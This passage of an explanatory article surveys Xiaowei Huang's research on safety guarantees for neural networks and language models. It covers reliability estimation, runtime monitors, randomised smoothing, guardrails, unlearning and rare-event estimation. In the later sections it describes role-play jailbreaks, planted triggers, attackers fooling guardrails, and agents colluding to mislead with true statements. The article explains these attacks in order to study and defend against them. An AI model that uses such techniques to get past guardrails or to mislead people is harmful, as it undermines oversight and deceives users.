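| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated λ by more than two-thirds. The two measures moved in opposite directions because λ also includes failures on altered versions of each image.

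The weighting in this version is questionable, however. Dong and colleagues assume that images appear in the dataset about as often as they would in use, so common images already turn up more often in a random sample. Weighting images by their probability counts their frequency twice. If two regions of equal size account for 90% and 10% of use, the rarer one gets a weight of about 1%. Most failures can occur on rare inputs, as the three-cell example shows.

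### The underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues tried the approach on a simulated underwater vehicle, in a project funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The vehicle, a BlueROV2 with a stereo camera, follows a route through a wave tank, inspects objects and docks itself. It has to recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The team trained the object detector, YOLOv3, on images from a larger simulated pool to keep it from learning the peculiarities of the tank.

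They first considered what would happen if a signal inside the vehicle arrived late, had the wrong value or did not arrive at all. In one chain of events, a wrong label leads to a wrong path and then to the loss of a safe distance from the object. A fault tree combines such chains and lets engineers work backwards from a tolerable risk of collision to the λ that the network must achieve.

To estimate λ, the team compressed each image from 196,608 values to eight and sampled cells with a radius of 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the estimate but made the detector worse on unaltered images. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 0.917 to 0.854. The drop was larger for the docking cage, from 0.911 to 0.715, which matters because the vehicle has to dock.

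The team also tested a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its detector's score from 0.988 to 0.801, and the score for the one-way sign from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues concluded that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness and make a system less reliable.

The underwater study does not establish that the vehicle is safe enough, because the team had no target to compare λ with. They suggested using the performance of human divers or remote operators as the target, but found little data on it. They assessed only the detector's labels, and left its ability to locate and track objects for later work.

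### The achievable guarantee

Bensalem and his co-authors, including Huang and Zhao, later argued that no existing method gives the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. Exact verification does not scale, and testing cannot show that no faults remain. Engineers can sometimes argue that conventional software is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults. Bensalem and his colleagues think this is unlikely for a neural network, because failures are too easy to find.

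They also give a reason that faster computers would not remove. Part of a network's error comes from its design and training, and developers can reduce that part. The rest, known as the Bayes error, remains even for the best possible classifier. If two people label the same blurred image differently, for example, no network can agree with both. The environment adds further uncertainty, since a car will meet conditions that its developers did not foresee. They therefore regard a deterministic guarantee as infeasible in practice and propose a statistical one:

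P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here err is the system's unknown error rate in use. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the developers would be more than 95% confident that the system errs on at most 1% of inputs.

They do not expect a network to meet this standard alone, so they pair it with a runtime monitor that checks each input. To build the monitor, developers record the network's internal activations on past inputs, group similar ones together and draw a box around each group. A box is positive if the network got the cases in it right and negative if it got them wrong. When a new input arrives, the monitor accepts the network's decision if the activations fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one. Rejecting every decision would be safe but would make the system useless, so developers have to balance safety against performance.

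The guarantee has two levels. The first bounds the error rate within each box, for instance with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. If a box contains 1,000 independent cases with two errors, the inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 4.1%. The second level bounds how often future inputs will fall outside the boxes that the monitor can assess with confidence.

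Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work. This is a large omission, because only the combination would give the guarantee they propose for the whole system. Combining them is also harder than it may look, because with 1,000 boxes and 95% confidence in each, about 50 of the bounds could be wrong. Developers also need fresh data for the bounds, since a box drawn around successful cases will look safer than it is if tested on those same cases.

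The paper ends by contrasting two views of safety. On the "binary" view, to which DLV belongs, engineers find the boundary within which a system is safe and can then operate it confidently there. On the "probabilistic" view, they estimate how likely various outcomes are and manage the risk. The paper adopts the probabilistic view for complex systems with AI components, but allows that the binary view may suit simpler ones.

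A regulator has to make a yes-or-no decision, even if the evidence for it is a probability. In their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they judge its safety by performance thresholds and accepted error.

### The limits of testing

Statistical evidence requires many tests when the acceptable error rate is very low. If a network's true error rate is 1%, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For an error rate below one in a million, the same confidence takes about three million tests without a failure.

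The tests also have to be independent. A camera running at 30 frames per second records about 300 nearly identical images in ten seconds, so Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first comes into view.

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that nobody can establish such a rate by testing software. Reaching 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini added that, without strong prior evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Butler and Finelli also rejected writing several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates, because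 different versions may fail on the same inputs.

This objection is decisive if the network alone must reach one failure in a billion. One reply is to require less reliability from the network, as the aviation committee does by stopping at level C. Littlewood and John Rushby later analysed a system in which a complex main channel has a backup simple enough that it may have no faults. Suppose the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the backup contains any fault. The two then fail together on at most about one demand in a million. About 3,000 tests could support the first figure, but engineers would have to support the second by proof and argument, which is feasible for a simple controller but not for a large network.

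Another reply is to combine tests with earlier evidence. Zhao and Strigini themselves worked on a Bayesian method that does this for self-driving cars. Dong and colleagues offer their reliability model as a source of that evidence. Using it reduces the number of road tests only if the model's assumptions are sound, including how it treats empty cells.

Neither reply deals with a change in the operational profile. In the three-cell example, if bad weather raises the share of the rare cell from 5% to 15% and lowers that of the common cell to 60%, λ rises from 0.0132 to 0.0331, although the network is the same. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continually during operation, which needs no human labelling, and watching for sudden shifts. That would work well for gradual changes, but after a sudden one the system runs on an outdated guarantee until someone notices, and entirely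 new conditions have no measured failure rate. A runtime monitor is more useful in these cases because it can warn about an unfamiliar input immediately.

A low average failure rate does not protect against an attacker, who can choose an input that the network gets wrong even if that input would rarely occur naturally.

### Randomised smoothing and conformal prediction

Randomised smoothing does protect against an attacker, as long as the change to the input is small enough. The user adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that, if this label has probability p > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, no change shorter than

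R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Length here means ordinary straight-line distance across all the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the average below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which all the noisy copies with other labels lie beyond a flat boundary, directly in the attacker's path. If they make up 10% of the copies, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, and the attacker has to move the image that far before half of the copies cross it.

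The user has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 1.23. The guarantee is therefore statistical, but its randomness comes from noise that the user generates, so a change in the operational profile does not affect it. The method needs many runs of the network for every decision, and it often lowers accuracy because the noise hides detail. The radius can also be tiny in practice. A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, changes each value by less than half of one colour level when values range from 0 to 1.

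According to his University of Liverpool homepage, Huang's group has extended randomised smoothing to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The certificate concerns the total reward collected over many steps, rather than a single label as in an ordinary certificate.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The user runs the network on labelled images it was not trained on and scores each image by how little confidence the network had in the right label. With 99 images and a target of 90%, the user takes the 90th-lowest score as a cutoff. For a new image, the set includes every label that scores no higher than the cutoff. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains that label at least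 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor network, but the sets may then be too large to be useful.

Huang's group has applied conformal prediction to image retrieval, the task of finding pictures in a collection that match a given one. The guarantee is about how often the returned set contains a true match.

On his homepage, Huang calls randomised smoothing and conformal prediction "the practical sweet spot" and says both provide "per-input certificates". The second description is accurate for randomised smoothing. Conformal prediction produces a set for each input, but its guarantee is an average over inputs and no longer holds if the operational profile changes. A system could meet a 90% coverage target by covering 95% of common inputs and none of the rarest 5%.

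## Language models and AI agents, 2023–2026

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It can fail in more ways than an image classifier. It might invent a legal precedent, reveal private information or write malware on request. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) asked which methods for checking classifiers could also work on language models. The survey cites more than 370 references, and a journal version followed in 2024.

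### What carries over from image classifiers

Huang and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into three classes. The first is inherent issues, such as false statements and faulty reasoning, which more data or better training may reduce. In August 2023, the researchers told five chatbots that Eve was Adam's wife and Alice was his daughter, then asked how Alice was related to Eve. GPT-4 answered "daughter", and the other four answered "granddaughter". The second class is attacks by people who poison the training data, plant hidden triggers or write prompts that override the developer's instructions. The third is unintended bugs, which are developers' mistakes, such as one that may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The researchers also count bias as a bug because better training data can reduce it, but by that reasoning many false statements would also be bugs.

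They then consider four techniques for dealing with these problems.

| Technique | Purpose | Difficulty with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification and evaluation | Find failures and estimate how common they are | Depends heavily on inventive human testers |
| Verification | Prove that a property holds | Models are huge, and their output varies between runs |
| Runtime monitoring | Catch doubtful inputs and outputs during use | Developers rarely disclose the training data, so nobody can say which inputs are unfamiliar |
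| Regulation and ethical use | Limit misuse that technical measures cannot prevent | Regulations lack workable measures |

Like the 2017 paper, the survey defines correctness by comparing the model's response with the one a human would give. This is trivial when the responses are labels, but comparing texts requires an "oracle" that decides whether they are similar enough, and nobody has a reliable one for open-ended text.

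Huang and colleagues expected methods that analyse a network's parameters to fail on large language models because of their size. They recommended black-box methods, which only run the model and examine its output. Statistical evaluation is the easiest to apply to these models because it needs only samples. Researchers had applied verification to small language classifiers, such as those that label a review positive or negative. One method, RanMASK, adapts randomised smoothing to text by hiding random words instead of adding noise.

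In 2023, the researchers found no work on verifying large models. They suggested compressing a model or training a smaller one to imitate it. But a proof about the smaller model would not cover the original, because the two can give different answers.

### Why local robustness does not suit text

Local robustness requires the same label for every input in a small region, but a question about preparing for a job interview has many good answers. A language model may also give a different answer each time because it usually picks words partly at random. A verifier that required identical answers would reject a good model and could pass one that always gave the same harmful advice.

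A small region of text is equally hard to define. Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by an amount too small to notice. Changing "with" to "without" in a question about taking medicine reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve the meaning. A verifier could consider only synonym substitutions, but a 20-word sentence with five alternatives for each word has 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, and these still leave out most paraphrases.

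Many dangerous inputs would also lie outside any such region. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, may surround a forbidden request with a long role-play, so that its wording has little in common with the plain request. A useful specification for a chatbot therefore has to cover the meaning of the chatbot's answers, for example by requiring that they never reveal a patient's diagnosis.

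### Guardrails

Guardrails are meant to enforce rules of this kind while a model is in use. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that examines a model's input, output or both, and determines whether and how to intervene, such as by blocking a request or changing an answer. Huang co-wrote the paper, which appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

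The researchers examined three open-source tools. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to sort messages into categories the user describes, so its reliability depends on how well it interprets them. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails turns a request into a list of numbers, finds the most similar stored examples and follows the dialogue rules written for them, so a poor match can trigger the wrong rule. Guardrails AI checks an answer against a written specification and prompts the model to try again if it fails.

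Dong and colleagues object that these tools provide a language for writing rules but no way to resolve conflicts between them. For example, a general rule against discussing guns would interfere with a crime-prevention system. Other guardrails block text above a chosen toxicity score, but the researchers see no "valid justification and assurance" for such thresholds. They also found that existing guardrails seldom have provable guarantees.

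They want developers to build guardrails as engineers build safety-critical software. Experts from several fields would first agree on precise requirements for a particular application. Learned components would handle common cases, for which there is plenty of data, and symbolic rules would handle rare ones. Developers would then certify each requirement statistically and write a safety argument linking the evidence to the claims.

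When requirements conflict, the researchers suggest finding the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design beats on every requirement. For example, guardrail A might block 99% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 10% of harmless ones, while B blocks 95% and wrongly refuses 2%. A third guardrail that blocks 94% and wrongly refuses 5% is worse than B on both measures, so developers can discard it. The choice between A and B depends on the application.

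This process would make the trade-offs explicit, but the paper does not build a guardrail to test it. Leaving rare cases to symbolic rules is also hard, because someone has to foresee a case before writing a rule for it.

*Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) compares six guardrail frameworks on eight properties. All six address false statements and toxicity, one addresses legality and none addresses robustness. The lack of robustness is a serious gap because an attacker who can fool the guardrail may not have to overcome any other safeguard.

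The 2025 survey also covers agents, systems that use a language model to plan and to act through software tools. A guardrail for an agent has to check actions as well as text, and the researchers call for stricter controls but don't specify them in detail. They add that anyone who can download a model's weights can alter the model to get around its protections. They conclude that guardrails are "necessary, though not sufficient", whereas the 2024 paper focused on designing them better.

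Other researchers disagree about how much of a guardrail should be learned. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for symbolic guardrails because nobody can reason formally about how a guardrail that relies on a language model will behave. One symbolic method is information-flow control, which restricts where an agent may send data. Each symbolic guardrail covers only a specific class of requirements. *PL-Guard* (2026) is closer to the mixed design that Huang's group wants. A neural network predicts which descriptions fit a message, and probabilistic logic combines those predictions into a decision. People can inspect the logic, but the decision will still be wrong if the network misclassifies the message.

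### Removing hazardous knowledge

Another approach, called unlearning, is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself, but changing weights to remove one kind of knowledge can damage another. *FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), whose last author is Xiaowei Huang, describes an unlearning method that uses one set of texts to forget and another to retain.

FALCON first looks for the layer where activations for the texts to forget and the texts to retain have the least mutual information, meaning that knowing one set of activations reveals the least about the other. It then trains the model to move activations for the texts to forget away from their original pattern while keeping those for the texts to retain close to theirs.

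Each goal gives a gradient, which determines how the weights should change. If the forgetting gradient g_F and the retention gradient g_R conflict, FALCON removes the conflicting part of g_F:

g_F′ = g_F − (g_F · g_R / ‖g_R‖²) g_R

For example, if g_R is (1, 0) and g_F is (−1, 2), their first components have opposite signs. The formula gives (0, 2), which keeps only the part of g_F that does not interfere with retention.

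The researchers tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and tested general knowledge with MMLU. Random guessing scores 25% on both. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 43.8% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 34.5% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
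| Zephyr-7B, FALCON | 26.7% | 25.3% | 57.4% |
| Yi-6B-Chat, original | 65.4% | 42.6% | 61.8% |
| Yi-6B-Chat, RMU | 50.8% | 33.5% | 59.6% |
| Yi-6B-Chat, FALCON | 27.7% | 25.3% | 60.3% |

FALCON lowered scores on hazardous knowledge to near the level of random guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. On Yi-6B-Chat, an automated search for prompts that would recover the lost knowledge raised the biology score to only 28.9% after 2,000 steps. When the researchers replaced the part of the training that separates the activations with a simpler version, the WMDP score stayed at 50.7%, so this part accounts for most of the reduction.

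These are strong results for models of 6 and 7 billion parameters, which the researchers acknowledge are relatively small. But a prompt search leaves the weights unchanged, and Hu and colleagues note that attackers can put unwanted information back into a model with retraining that takes little compute. A score near 25% also shows only that the model fails these questions, and it gives no bound on what someone could still extract in other ways.

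### Misleading with true statements

*Lying with Truths*, which Huang co-authored, won an Outstanding Paper Award at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026. According to Huang's University of Liverpool homepage, the paper shows that colluding agents can steer a victim's beliefs using only truthful fragments of evidence. This threat does not fit the assumption behind both unlearning and guardrails that the harm lies in particular information or messages.

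People can do the same. Someone who mentions that a restaurant changed its supplier on Monday and that a customer fell ill on Tuesday implies that the supplier is to blame. Both statements may be true even if the customer caught a virus at work. A guardrail that fact-checks each message would allow both, and a guarantee that 99.9% of messages are accurate would not help. A monitor would have to check which facts the agents chose, what they left out and whether they were working together.

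### Estimating very rare failures

Huang also has a project under the Alignment Project, a funding programme led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Huang's project develops rare-event estimation for AI agents, targeting jailbreaks and socially deceptive behaviour.

Ordinary sampling is a poor way to measure rare failures. If a model fails in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly find no failures, yet a service that handles 100 million will fail about 100 times. With n tests and a failure probability p, the typical relative error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(np). Measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10% therefore takes 100 million tests.

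Splitting breaks the rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose a score measures how close a conversation comes to failure. Researchers run 1,000 conversations and keep the 100 or so with the highest scores. They make varied copies of these until they have 1,000 new conversations, all at least as close to failure as the ones they kept, and repeat. If one conversation in ten reaches each new level and the sixth level is failure, the probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes about 6,000 runs and gives a relative error of about 23% if the conversations are independent. Ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million runs for the same accuracy. In practice, the copies resemble one another, so the error is larger.

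Importance sampling tests risky inputs more often than they occur in use, then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is of a risky type and the model fails on 10% of those, so these failures occur on one prompt in a million. If researchers made half of 1,000 test prompts risky, they would see about 50 failures. Risky prompts are 50,000 times as common in the test as in use, so researchers weight each failure by 1/50,000. The estimated failure rate is 50/(1,000 × 50,000), which matches the actual rate of one in a million.

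In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate how often small language models produce outputs too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling worked better than both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolated from a model's internal values.

Importance sampling and splitting both need an operational profile. For jailbreaks, this means assigning probabilities to what attackers will try, but attackers can change their methods in response to the defences. Splitting also needs a score that rises before a failure, so it can miss failures in a model that behaves perfectly until a particular phrase appears. Importance sampling can miss failures outside the types of input that researchers thought to test more often.

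The judge that identifies failures must also be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one safe conversation in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber one-in-a-million failures by about 1,000 to one. Deception makes accurate judging harder because a successful deception may look like an honest answer.

### RobustifAI

Huang coordinates RobustifAI, a €9.3 million EU project that runs from 2025 to 2028 with 18 partners in 11 countries. The partners include Collins Aerospace, Siemens, Thales and the Hebrew University, where Katz, who developed Reluplex, is involved in the project. The project combines neural networks with logic and formal verification. It also aims to help generative AI detect its own false statements and changes in its inputs, and to involve affected people at every stage of development.

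The three use cases are autonomous driving, service robots for patient care, and a security operations centre, where staff watch for cyberattacks. The homepage pairs them with operational, user and technical robustness respectively. The use cases should be a harder test of Huang's approach than a chatbot benchmark. A care robot, for example, has to handle unclear instructions from patients as well as errors in its own perception.

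### Two other approaches to guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a three-part system to provide stronger evidence of safety than tests can. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a quantitative bound that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

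In their guardrails paper, Dong and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. They put common attacks at level 1, some testing methods at 5 or 6, and methods such as DeepGO and randomised smoothing between 7 and 9. The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the importance of what it proves, so a level 9 result about a few pixels provides little evidence about whether an agent is safe.

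The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof applies only to the world described in the model. Engineers can model a lift well enough to prove that its doors stay shut between floors, but nobody can model how millions of people will respond to a chatbot's advice. Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty and need only cover a limited task. That reply is persuasive for an industrial controller, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

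Gagandeep Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, certifies the language model's behaviour directly, without a world model. His group defines a probability distribution over prompts or whole conversations, samples from it and calculates a confidence interval for the rate of bad answers. If 20 of 1,000 sampled conversations go wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. In 2025, the group applied this method to dangerous answers in multi-turn conversations, and the certified lower bound on their rate reached 70% for the worst model.

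BEAVER, a tool that Singh's group presented in December 2025, computes deterministic bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt obeys a rule. It explores the possible answers word by word and adds up their probabilities. Suppose finished answers that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.80, answers that have already broken it have 0.05, and unfinished ones have 0.15. The probability of obeying the rule is then between 0.80 and 0.95, and further searching narrows the range. The method requires a rule that a program can check and that an answer, once it has broken the rule, cannot satisfy by adding more words, such as a ban on printing a password.

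Singh's certificates are more concrete than anything Huang's group has proposed for language models, and they fill part of the gap that Huang and colleagues found in 2023. Their main limitation is that each certificate covers only the prompts or the distribution that the researchers chose. A model with a certified failure rate of at most 1% over one set of conversations could still fail every time on a jailbreak outside that set.

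Huang's approach relies on several layers, such as unlearning, guardrails and monitors. Its weakness is that the layers may fail on the same inputs, a problem Butler and Finelli also saw in combining several versions of a program. This is a real possibility when the guardrail is another language model trained on similar text. Researchers can test all the layers as one system to avoid assuming that they fail independently, but the combined failures may then be so rare that researchers need the estimation methods described above, with their assumptions.

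### Views on regulation

Huang's public statements mostly concern certification and standards. On his homepage, he says that every AI system in a safety-critical setting should have a certification guarantee. The media contributions he lists there concern privacy-preserving machine learning and false statements by chatbots. He belongs to the College of Experts of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

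In the 2023 survey, Huang and his co-authors describe the debate over a six-month pause in AI development as a sign of anxiety and disagreement, without taking a side. They write that people generally agree on the need for regulation, but regulations lack the workable measures found in industrial standards. They offer their verification and validation framework as one way to provide such measures. They accept that it may be impossible to build a language model that nobody can abuse, so technical measures may not be enough.

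They call urgently for standards, and ask whether guardrails should themselves be verified. They also want computer science students to learn formal verification and statistics, because companies often ask engineers without this training to build safety-critical AI. Standards for language models may take time. The draft aviation standard would not cover these models, because they learn mostly from unlabelled text.
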